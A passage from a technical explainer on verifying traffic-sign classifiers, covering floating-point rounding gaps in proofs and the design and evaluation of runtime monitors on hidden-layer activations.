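For example, suppose the verifier calculates the sum above as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, from left to right. No step needs rounding, so it obtains the interval from 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers. A program that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 first rounds the result to 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³ and outputs 0, which is outside the interval. More digits in the verifier would not help, because its answer is already exact. If the verifier instead follows the program's order, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes an interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2.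 Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

Interval bounds are sound for the program if the verifier performs operations in the same order as the program, with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier must cover every order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest result is NP-hard. They also constructed networks that behave differently depending on the computer's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed the fault in at least some of them.

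### Verifying the program itself

One response is to verify the program's code instead of the mathematical network. General-purpose software verifiers can analyse C programs, including the rounding of each operation. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

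On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems with ten errors, and the 2026 version solved only 114, without errors.

Size was the main obstacle. In one group of 108 problems, ESBMC solved 16, and ten of those involved networks with only four units per layer. Manino and colleagues put the limit of current tools at 64 to 512 units. The winning sign classifier has more than 450 times as many ReLUs as the largest of these networks. This approach could suit a tiny network on a microcontroller, but not a typical image classifier. A proof about C code also relies on the compiler and the chip working correctly.

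### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Another response is to prove a bound for the real-valued network and subtract the largest possible rounding error. For a sum s of n products, a standard result of numerical analysis limits the error in the computed value ŝ, whatever the order of the additions:

$$|\hat s - s| \;\le\; \frac{n u}{1 - n u}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i x_i|$$

Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for single precision and 2⁻⁵³ for double, and the formula holds only if no number is too large or too small for the format. For the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, it allows an error of about 6, which covers both possible answers, 0 and 1. A verifier that used this bound would return "unknown" instead of a wrong proof.

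The formula works for layers of any size, but the allowance grows quickly with depth. Suppose every weight in the winning sign classifier has size 0.05 and no activation exceeds 1. A unit in the third convolution sums 2,400 products, and its own rounding error in single precision is at most 0.017. Each later layer can multiply the errors it receives by 15 to more than 100. By the final scores, the worst-case allowance is over 2,000, far too large to be useful for a margin of 0.7. In double precision, the same calculation gives about 0.000005 per score.

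A developer could therefore make the proof cover the deployed program by running the classifier in double precision, although this doubles its memory use and is much slower on many graphics processors. Tighter error bounds might make single precision workable. The formula doesn't apply directly to libraries that compute convolutions by a different method.

### Whole numbers instead of floating point

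A quantised network stores each weight and activation in only a few bits, often as a whole multiple of a fixed step, which is called fixed-point arithmetic. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as the total fits in the available memory. The product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so 2,400 products add up to less than 40 million, well below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion.

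The program still has to round each total back to 8 bits, but it does so once and by a fixed rule, so a verifier can allow for a rounding error of up to half a step in either direction. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative for this reason. The developer must verify the quantised network, because a proof about the original doesn't apply to it.

Exact verification of quantized networks may be harder than verification with real numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that a bit-exact version of the problem is PSPACE-hard. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems harder than any in NP.

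The binarised traffic-sign networks from the competition are an extreme case of quantisation. One has 1,005,584 weights, all −1 or +1, and no other parameters. The other two have binary weights plus 832 and 2,368 real-valued parameters. Quantisation can make a proof match the program, but the property being checked can still be false. α,β-CROWN could handle all three sizes, but it found only counterexamples and no proofs.

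### When the gap matters

Accidental rounding rarely decides a classification. Manino and colleagues translated problems from the verification competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. The violations no longer occurred in only 2 of 208 problems, which they dropped. These were small control networks, but ordinary rounding errors in a single-precision image classifier are also usually far smaller than a margin of 0.7.

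The risk is greatest where the smallest margin in the box is close to zero. A verifier normally stops as soon as its lower bound is positive, so a successful proof may guarantee a margin of only 0.0000001. The engineer can require a larger margin by changing the specification from "margin above 0" to "margin above 0.001". Comparing the car's scores with a high-precision calculation on the test images then indicates whether 0.001 comfortably covers the differences between them. This check takes little extra work, but it doesn't prove that 0.001 is enough.

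Rounding matters much more if the car uses a shorter number format. BFloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network hardware, keeps only eight significant binary digits. It rounds scores of 8.14 and 8.10 to the same value, 8.125, so a margin of 0.04 becomes a tie.

Someone who can supply or alter the network can deliberately design it to pass verification but fail on the car's computer, even if rounding errors are usually small. The developer therefore needs to control who can change the weights and to test the classifier on the hardware that will run it.

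### What an assessor should check

The first check is that the deployed weights are the ones that were verified. After verification, conversion tools may merge layers, remove small weights or store numbers in fewer bits. A cryptographic hash can show that the weight file is unchanged, but if a tool has converted the file, the assessor needs a proof for the converted version.

The car's preprocessing must also match the preprocessing used for the proof. The verifier usually starts from an array that is already cropped, resized and scaled. If the car's program divides pixel values by 256 instead of 255, a white pixel darkens by 1/256, which is nearly all the change that a proof with a radius of 1/255 allows. The assessor can run stored camera frames through the car's software and compare the resulting arrays, number by number, with those in the specifications.

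The developer should also record the settings that affect the arithmetic, including the number format, library versions, compiler options and the number of images processed at once. Some compiler options let the compiler reorder additions, so if the proof assumes a fixed order, the assessor should confirm that the hardware follows it. If the proof allows for rounding error, that allowance must cover the number format and convolution method that the car uses.

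Finally, the engineer should replay every counterexample on the target hardware. A counterexample that does not reproduce there still matters, because a nearby image or a software update may bring it back. The engineer should also replay the images with the smallest proved margins. If one of them gets the wrong label, the proof does not hold for the deployed program, whichever of the two gaps caused the error.

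## Building a monitor on the hidden layers

Almost every image from a car's camera lies outside the boxes that a verifier has certified. A runtime monitor checks each image as it arrives. If a classifier outputs "30" but the activations in its last hidden layer are very different from those for the training images of "30" signs, there is reason to doubt the label.

Most designs follow the same procedure:

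1. Choose one or more hidden layers.
2. Run the trained network on the training images and record the activations in those layers, usually only for images that the network classifies correctly.
3. Reduce the recorded activations for each class to a summary that is small enough to store in the car.
4. Use separate validation images to decide how far a new image's activations may lie from the summary.
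5. On the road, let the network classify each image, then compare its activations with the summary for the class it chose.
6. If they differ too much, raise an alarm.

The car's designers decide what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. A speed-limit display could go blank, wait for the next image or take the limit from a digital map. Adding the monitor doesn't change the network, so earlier test results and proofs about the network still apply.

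### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reduces each activation to one bit, which is 1 if the ReLU output is positive and 0 if it is zero. Suppose a layer has four units, and the training images of one class produced the patterns 1100 and 1110. A new image produces 0110. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, so 0110 is at distance 1 from 1110 and distance 2 from 1100. A monitor that requires an exact match flags the image, while one that allows a distance of 1 accepts it.

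The allowed distance has a large effect. With these two stored patterns, the monitor accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns at distance 1. At distance 2 it accepts 14, which makes it almost useless.

The program stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another, so a lookup takes at most one step per unit. To also accept patterns at distance 1, it ignores each bit in turn. For example, 1100 becomes −100, 1−00, 11−0 and 110−, where the dash stands for either value. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the units that most affect the score of the class in question. In the last hidden layer, these are the units whose weights to that score are largest in absolute value.

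They built such a monitor for the stop-sign class of a GTSRB classifier, using 21 of the 84 units in its last hidden layer.

| Allowed distance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, with 79 flagged at distance 0 and 11 at distance 3. If those counts are right, the larger distance cut false alarms from 71 to 5, while the number of errors caught fell only from 8 to 6. Distance 3 is the better setting here, but six errors are too few to predict how the monitor would perform on the road.

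An alarm always means that the new pattern is further than the allowed distance from every stored one, but the network's label may still be correct. Even at distance 3, the network had classified nearly half of the flagged images correctly.

The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes using a graphics processor to compare the new pattern with all the stored ones at once, which avoids the decision diagram and its size limit. The patterns still don't record the size of each activation, so a unit that outputs 0.01 and one that outputs 50 both count as 1. Using two bits per unit distinguishes four ranges of values, but the Hamming distance then no longer equals the number of units that differ.

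### Boxes of smallest and largest values

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the smallest and largest activation of every unit for each class. The monitor raises an alarm if any unit's activation falls outside its range. The ranges for a class form a box of activation values, unlike the boxes of pixel values that verifiers use.

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two units. Four correctly classified images produce the activations (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), rounded to two decimals. A box around all four also contains (0.58, 0.56), which lies in the gap between the first two points and the last two.

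Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide the activations into groups before drawing the boxes. They use k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest mean, and they add groups until another would bring little improvement. In the example, two groups give two small boxes, and the monitor now flags (0.58, 0.56).

Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations of misclassified images. In their example, the network wrongly assigns two more images to the same class, with activations (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38). Their monitor accepts a new image if it falls only in a box of correct classifications, reports "uncertain" if it falls in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. One large box around the correct images would contain the whole box of errors, so the monitor would report "uncertain" for every point there. Using two small boxes instead removes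 the overlap, and the monitor rejects those points. If many images remain uncertain even with small boxes, that layer probably doesn't separate the network's correct and incorrect answers well.

Making the boxes smaller eventually stops helping. In the extreme case, every box contains a single training image and the monitor flags almost everything else. To measure how far the clustering has gone, Wu and colleagues divide the single large box into equal cells and count how many the small boxes touch. Another of their examples has five points, and its two small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells. They also found that choosing the clustering setting separately for each class worked better than using one setting for all classes.

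The boxes need enough training images to cover the normal range of each unit. GTSRB has only about 900 images per class on average, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clustering for it and enlarged every box by 10%. Ideally, no further image of a known class would widen any box, and every correct classification would pass, but nobody can confirm that a real monitor has reached this point. A box can also be too wide, because one strange training image can stretch it permanently.

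A box needs only two numbers per unit, and checking boxes on several layers took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. By contrast, when Henzinger and colleagues tried to store on/off patterns for all 84 units of the traffic-sign layer in a decision diagram, they ran out of memory at 8 GB. They also tested octagons, which constrain pairs of units as well as single units. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers caught more errors with fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

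### Distances and densities

A box treats every point inside it alike, even one in a corner far from every training image. A distance score instead measures how unusual the activations are. For a single unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the simplest score is the Z-score, (a − μ)/σ. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 99.7% of ordinary images have a Z-score between −3 and 3. But a monitor that flags an image when any of 84 independent units falls outside this range would flag about a fifth of ordinary images.

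Separate tests also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the units vary together:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-\mu)}$$

Here a is the list of activations, μ the list of their means and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Suppose two units each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. At (1.5, 1.5) the distance is about 1.5, which is ordinary. At (1.5, −1.5) each unit is still within its usual range, but the distance is 6.7, because units that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions.

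The formula works best when the activations of a class form a single oval cloud. Activations after a ReLU often don't, because many are exactly zero. If a class has fewer training images than the layer has units, Σ has no inverse, so developers usually estimate one matrix for all classes.

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the cloud of activations. The monitor stores the activations of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's activations to the closest stored ones, or to the tenth closest. Using the tenth closest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The amount of computation grows with the size of the training set. For the 39,209 training images of GTSRB and a layer of 300 units, comparing a new image with every training image takes about 12 million multiplications, roughly a tenth of what the competition-winning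 sign classifier needs. With a million training images, the monitor would need more than twice as much computation as the classifier.

A density score adds up the influence of all the training images instead of using only the closest:

$$\hat f(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} K_h(a - a_i)$$

A bell-shaped curve K_h of width h is centred on each of the m stored activations aᵢ. If h is too small, the density is high only right next to the training images. If h is too large, the differences between ordinary and unusual images disappear.

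### Classes suggested by earlier layers

SelfChecker, described in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021), uses these densities to infer a class from each layer. It builds on the finding that a network's inner layers sometimes indicate the correct class when the final layer is wrong.

SelfChecker estimates a separate density for every combination of layer and class. For a new image, it infers a class from each layer by choosing the one for which that layer's activations have the highest density. It provisionally raises an alarm if the classes inferred from at least half of a selected group of layers differ from the network's prediction. In one example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the classes inferred from its three convolutional layers are 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three differ from the network's label, so SelfChecker raises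 an alarm and proposes 6 instead.

A second vote, which may use different layers, then produces the proposed label. If this label matches the network's label, SelfChecker withdraws the alarm. The second vote can also raise an alarm that the first one missed. Replacing the network's label with the proposed one is less useful. It raised accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on average for data with 10 classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points for data with 100 classes.

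SelfChecker adds about 35 milliseconds per image on average. A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that driving would require a faster version. They also assume that images in deployment resemble the training data, so they suggest running a separate check for out-of-distribution inputs first.

Dissector, which Xiao and colleagues used for comparison, trains a small extra classifier on each of several hidden layers. It checks how well their outputs support the network's final answer, weighting the layers differently. The extra classifiers may learn something that densities miss, but according to Xiao and colleagues, building them takes a lot of manual work. The developer also has to choose the alarm threshold.

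### Monitors trained on errors

Another approach is to train a second network to predict when the classifier is wrong. The second network needs many examples of errors, but a classifier that gets 99% of its training images right provides few. Developers can use errors on separate validation images or create more by distorting images.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, July 2026) does both. Its monitor reads the activations at five points in a ResNet50 that classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It flattens each array of activations into a sequence and treats it as a signal, like a sound recording. A short-time Fourier transform measures the frequencies in different parts of the signal, wavelets measure variation at several scales, and a few statistics such as mean and variance describe the values. Together these give 112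 numbers at each point. A small recurrent network processes the five lists in order and outputs the probability of an error. The monitor has 1.3 million parameters, about 5% as many as the classifier.

Arunan reports the result as AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct classification. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The average over three training runs was 79.0%, but the runs scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of the three monitors did no better than guessing.

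The results also give little support to the spectral idea. Removing the Fourier transform raised the first run's score from 90.9% to 95.8%, although Arunan cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The paper's main measure, "spectral drift" (the change in frequencies from one layer to the next), was only 1.9% higher for errors than for correct classifications. If both groups follow normal distributions, the reported effect size of 0.16 means that an error would have higher drift than a correct classification about 55% of the time.

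The comparison with simpler methods is also open to doubt. The softmax score reached 50.5%, which is surprisingly low for a classifier with 94% accuracy. Arunan took the natural errors for both training and the reported scores from the validation set, without describing how they were split. On a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, the monitor scored 51.9%. The method is best treated as an early experiment.

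### Which layers to monitor

Most of these monitors use layers near the output, because those layers are small and images of the same class tend to produce similar activations there. But these layers have discarded much of the information in the image. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that uses images of the road to compute the next point for a car to drive to. They tried to train a detector to tell from the network's late activations whether there was traffic in adjacent lanes. The detector did little better than chance, probably because the network didn't need that information for its output. A monitor on the same layers would be equally unable to detect anything unusual about that traffic.

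Early layers retain more of the image, including noise and blur, but they are large. The first convolution of the winning sign classifier has 100 arrays of 42 × 42, or 176,400 activations. One box for each of the 43 classes would require about 15 million numbers, ten times the number of weights in the network.

Pooling solves the storage problem. SelfChecker averages each array into one number, which would reduce the layer to 100 numbers. It also drops units that barely vary. But averaging hides local changes. If one of the 1,764 activations in an array rises by 10, the average rises by less than 0.006. Averaging is therefore better suited to detecting disturbances that affect the whole image, such as fog, than to detecting a small sticker.

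Monitoring more layers doesn't always help. Henzinger and colleagues accept an image only if every monitored layer accepts it, so each extra layer can only add alarms. On handwritten digits, monitoring the last hidden layer alone was enough when the network had learned most of the ten digits. When it had learned only a few, monitoring several layers together caught more of the unfamiliar digits than monitoring any one layer.

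SelfChecker tries every combination of layers for each class and keeps the one that works best on validation images. A 16-layer network has 65,535 combinations per class. In a test without the second vote, where the classifier made 625 errors on pictures of clothing, the chosen layers caught 317 errors with 329 false alarms, while using all the layers caught 209 errors with 230 false alarms. With so many combinations, some may do well on the validation images by chance, so the developer needs fresh images to measure the final monitor.

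### A proven tolerance for small changes

A slight change in lighting can push an activation just outside its recorded range. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem on a laboratory race track, where monitors raised too many false alarms. The solution is to use the same bounds that verifiers compute to record, for each training image, a range that contains the activations of every image within a distance Δ of it, rather than only the training image's own activations.

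The three-pixel network from the earlier discussion of verification methods shows the difference between an ordinary monitor and a robust one. For the image (0.8, 0.5, 0.4), both ReLU outputs are positive, so an ordinary monitor stores the pattern 11. The slightly different image (0.8, 0.45, 0.5) produces 10, which raises an alarm if 11 is the only stored pattern. The earlier interval bounds showed that only the second unit is unstable for changes of up to 0.1, so with Δ = 0.1 the robust monitor stores both 11 and 10 and accepts the new image.

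The guarantee for a new image x and any training image t is

$$\text{if } |a^{(p)}_j(x) - a^{(p)}_j(t)| \le \Delta \text{ for every unit } j \text{ of layer } p, \text{ then } x \text{ raises no alarm}$$

where a⁽ᵖ⁾ are the activations of layer p, and p = 0 means the pixels themselves. This rules out one kind of false alarm. It doesn't promise that the monitor will flag images further away, or that the labels of nearby images are correct. In fact, the guarantee can work against safety. This monitor keeps one summary for all classes, so if an attacker changes a training image by less than Δ and flips its label, the monitor is certain to stay silent. The developer would need to prove local robustness separately to exclude such cases.

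Interval bounds widen with depth, so a monitor built from them in a deep network may accept almost any input. The developer can keep the ranges narrower by applying the tolerance at a later layer, but Δ then no longer represents a number of brightness steps.

In the laboratory, the method reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At 30 images per second, 0.125% is still one false alarm every 27 seconds on average. The network in this test computed points for a vehicle to follow and did not classify images. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before, but gives no figures. Some of the other monitors had no false alarms but also raised few warnings.

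### Proofs that start at a hidden layer

A monitor can also check an assumption that a proof depends on. The developer records the range of activations in one hidden layer and uses a verifier to prove a property for every combination of values in that range. The proof covers only the layers after that one. On the road, the monitor checks that the activations are in the range.

Suppose that on the training images, the first ReLU output of the three-pixel network stayed between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second between 0 and 0.4. The margin is their sum minus 0.15, so it is at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.15 = 0.05 in these ranges. Every image that passes the monitor therefore gets the same label, even if it looks nothing like the training images. The verifier can prove this without analysing the convolution.

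But the label also has to suit the image. For Audi's network, Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove that it never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. A right-hand bend is as hard to define in pixels as a stop sign, so they trained a small detector to recognise one from the activations of the same hidden layer. The verifier then has to prove

$$\text{for all } a \in S: \quad \text{if } h(a) = 1, \text{ then } g(a) \text{ is not "far left"}$$

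where S is the recorded range, h the detector and g the remaining layers of the network. If the proof succeeds, at least one of the following is true of every image: the monitor raises an alarm, the detector reports no right-hand bend, or the network doesn't steer far left.

The proof doesn't cover bends that the detector misses. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 2% of those, the proof leaves out 0.2% of all images. That figure has to come from testing, so the overall guarantee is statistical even though the proof is exact. The proof also doesn't cover images that raise an alarm, so the car needs a safe response to them.

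A separate range for each unit was often too loose for a proof, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units, which the car can compute quickly. They proved some properties of this kind, including the one about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the fault lay in the network itself.

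The recorded range came from one stretch of a German motorway, so the monitor might raise alarms constantly on other roads. A wider range would reduce these alarms, but it would also make the property harder to prove and possibly false. A developer trying to prove that the sign classifier never reads a triangular sign as a speed limit, for example, would face the same trade-off.

### Faults in memory and in the image

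All the monitors described so far were designed for a computer that works correctly. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor from Intel that also checks for memory faults. A flipped bit in memory typically makes a few activations enormous, while noise or blur in the image shifts many activations slightly.

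The monitor first sums each array of activations in a convolutional layer. It then sorts the sums and records the smallest, the largest and nine at evenly spaced positions between them in the sorted list. These eleven values are called quantiles. A memory fault mainly raises the largest value, while a disturbed image shifts the middle ones. The monitor compares each quantile with its range on fault-free training images. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, then determines whether there is a fault and which kind.

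Knowing the kind of fault is useful because the car could reload the network's weights after a memory fault, but a faulty camera would need cleaning or replacing. For most of the networks, two quantiles from two layers were enough. One layer was usually near the output, because a fault in the last layers does not affect earlier ones, and the other was in the first half of the network, where disturbed images are easiest to recognise.

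Geissler and colleagues report up to about 96% precision, the share of alarms that are right, and about 98% recall, the share of faults that raise an alarm. The overhead is "as little as 0.3%" of the network's running time. These figures look less favourable for a sign classifier once the details are known:

- The overhead was 0.3% to 1.6% for networks that locate objects in a scene. For the two image classifiers, it was 10.7% (ResNet50) and 53.8% (AlexNet), because they need less computation to begin with.
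- Average precision hides weaker results for single kinds of fault. On ResNet50, only 75.8% of the alarms for noise were right, even with all quantiles in use.
- The decision tree learned from the same kinds of fault that it later had to detect, namely noise, blur, low contrast and flipped bits. The test didn't include snow, stickers or unknown signs.
- A fault counted only if it changed the network's output. A clean image that the network misread was not an error in this test.

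The monitor's precision depends heavily on how often faults occur. Geissler and colleagues inserted faults deliberately, so faulty data outnumbered fault-free data by about two to one, but faults would be rare in a car. At best, the monitor correctly raised no alarm in 99.8% of fault-free cases, averaged over the kinds of fault. If that rate held on the road and memory faults changed one classification in a million, the monitor would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every real fault, a precision of about 0.05%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the computer reload its weights, but not if it makes the car brake.

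## Measuring whether a monitor catches errors

On labelled test images, an engineer can compare a monitor's alarms with the classifier's actual errors. Let e be the share of images that the classifier gets wrong. Recall, R, is the share of those errors that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct classifications that it flags. Two other measures follow from these three numbers. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and the accepted error rate is the share of wrong labels among the images that the monitor doesn't flag:

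$$\text{precision} = \frac{eR}{eR + (1-e)F}, \qquad \text{accepted error rate} = \frac{e(1-R)}{e(1-R) + (1-e)(1-F)}$$

### SelfChecker on 10,000 images

For SelfChecker, the monitor that infers a class from each layer, Xiao and colleagues report an average recall of 60.56% and an average false alarm rate of 2.04%. Suppose that it achieves the same rates on a sign classifier that mislabels 2% of images. For 10,000 images, the expected counts are:

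| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 121 | 79 | 200 |
| Correct label | 200 | 9,600 | 9,800 |
| Total | 321 | 9,679 | 10,000 |

The error rate among accepted images is 79/9,679, or about 0.8%, down from 2%. But 62% of the alarms are false.

Recall and the accepted error rate matter most directly for safety, because they depend on the errors that still reach the driver. Neither is enough alone, since a monitor that flags every image has a recall of 100%. The false alarm rate measures how often the monitor rejects correct answers. False alarms also affect safety if they make the car brake, or if most alarms are false and drivers learn to ignore them.

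As with Intel's memory-fault monitor, precision depends on how common errors are. If half of the test images produced errors, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 97% instead of 38%.

SelfChecker's averages also combine very different results. They cover ten combinations of network and image set, with error rates from 0.6% to 33%. Two networks for CIFAR-100, with false alarm rates of about 7%, account for two thirds of the average false alarm rate. On a digit classifier that was wrong 1.1% of the time, SelfChecker had a recall of 74% and a false alarm rate of 0.31%, so nearly three quarters of its alarms were right. An engineer therefore has to measure recall and false alarms on the network being monitored.

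### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. AUROC, the chance that a random error scores higher than a random correct classification, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the average recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. If users tolerate a false alarm rate of at most 1%, 99% of that range consists of rates they wouldn't accept.

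In a hypothetical comparison, monitor A scores half of the errors higher than any correct classification but cannot distinguish the other half from correct classifications. Monitor B's scores form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for errors and one for correct classifications.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 50% | 30% |
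| Recall at 20% false alarms | 60% | 83% |

Monitor A is better for the sign classifier, even though B has the higher AUROC. At a 1% false-alarm rate, A would catch about 101 of the 200 errors and B about 61.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) adds that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that a developer can find it. Many papers also report recall at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct classifications. For the sign classifier, that threshold still produces 490 false alarms, so 71% of alarms would be false even if the monitor caught all 200 errors.

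Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are much rarer than correct answers. This measure gives more weight to false alarms, but like precision, it depends on the share of errors in the test set.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong labels

Developers often test a monitor by mixing ordinary test images with images from another source and measuring how well it separates the two, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this is the wrong test because a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong answers.

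In one example, a standard convolutional network labelled 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when the images were brightened by a factor of 2, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. There is no obvious point at which a brightened photograph becomes out-of-distribution. Suppose the threshold is set just below a factor of 2, and a detector perfectly separates the original images from those brightened by a factor of 2. On equal numbers of each, about 80% of its alarms would be false, and it would still miss about a quarter of the network's errors, all of them on the original images.

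Guérin and colleagues tested this more widely, using two network designs and 27 pairings of ordinary and unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 scenarios. Some unfamiliar images showed new classes, some were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and others came from adversarial attacks. Since the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Its median recall for errors was below 93% even for new classes, where every answer is wrong by definition. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks, and many of the alarms there were false.

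Which monitor looks best also depends on the test. Guérin and colleagues compared six methods in all 54 scenarios. The boxes of activation ranges described earlier clearly had the highest recall for errors, but they had no such advantage in detecting unfamiliar images.

They therefore propose scoring a monitor on the errors of the specific network it protects. Let f(x) be the network's label and Ω(x) the correct one. The ideal monitor is

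$$m_f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 is an alarm. If the developer retrains the network, f changes and so does the ideal monitor, so the old scores no longer apply. The definition also suggests leaving misclassified training images out of the monitor's reference data. For the simplest box monitor, this raised average recall from 75% to 77% and left precision at about 68%.

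A score based on errors still depends on which images the test includes. If the test has no images of snow, the score leaves out any errors the classifier makes in snow. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping unfamiliar images in the test set but counting an alarm as right only if the classifier's label was wrong. By contrast, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that checking a monitor may only require testing whether it flags synthetically altered data.

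The one good reason to flag an image that the network labels correctly is that the image falls outside the approved operating conditions. The safety case doesn't cover such images, and a correct answer on one may be luck. A developer can justify rejecting them as a matter of policy, but should then report the correct answers lost as a result.

### The softmax score as a baseline

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the top softmax score falls below a threshold. It needs no stored activations and almost no computing, so a hidden-layer monitor is worth building only if it catches errors better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) tested methods from research fields that had rarely compared their results, and none of the prevalent methods outperformed a softmax baseline across a range of realistic causes of failure. Results varied between image sets,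 so a method can still outperform the baseline on a particular one. The study predates the newer monitors, so their developers have to make the comparison themselves.

Xiao and colleagues did not compare SelfChecker with softmax scores. They rejected softmax scores because 63% of the errors of one CIFAR-10 network had a top score above 0.8, and compared SelfChecker with three more elaborate monitors instead. The network is therefore overconfident, but a softmax monitor can still work if errors score lower than correct classifications. For example, if nearly all correct classifications scored above 0.99, a threshold of 0.99 could work well. SelfChecker caught 49% of errors on a network of this type with 1.2% false alarms. Without softmax's recall at the same false alarm rate, we cannot tell how much the hidden layers contributed.

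Rounding can make the baseline look worse than it is. In single precision, the softmax output is exactly 1 whether an image's top score leads all 42 other sign classes by 25 or by 35, so the monitor cannot rank two such images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* therefore recommends computing softmax from 64-bit scores, or first dividing the scores by a constant called the temperature. Dividing by 10 reduces these leads to 2.5 and 3.5, which give different outputs even in single precision.

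### Repeating the published results

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce SelfChecker and a second monitor, DeepInfer. DeepInfer works backwards through the network to derive conditions that the input should satisfy. They were also the first to test Prophecy, a tool that learns rules about activations, as an error monitor. They left out softmax, citing earlier findings that it is unreliable.

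SelfChecker's published code included only one of its networks, an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 80.45% accuracy. On that network, Pinconschi and colleagues measured a recall of 64.0% and a false alarm rate of 3.0%, compared with 61.9% and 2.0% in the original paper. They consider the differences minor, but for a classifier with a 2% error rate, the higher false alarm rate would mean about 90 more false alarms per 10,000 images. DeepInfer's results matched the original ones for the house-price and diabetes data, but not for the bank-marketing and credit data.

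DeepInfer and SelfChecker each needed changes to work on the other's kind of data. DeepInfer stopped with an error on images, so Pinconschi and colleagues applied its conditions to an inner layer and skipped the layers it couldn't process. SelfChecker failed on tables of numbers until the team changed its density estimate. Even then, it flagged every case for one bank-marketing network, while DeepInfer flagged none for three other networks.

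The table gives the results on the CIFAR-10 network. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between alarms and errors. It is 1 for a perfect monitor, around 0 for random alarms, and 0.46 for the 10,000-image example above.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Recall | False alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,251 | 704 | 239 | 64.0% | 3.0% | 0.68 |
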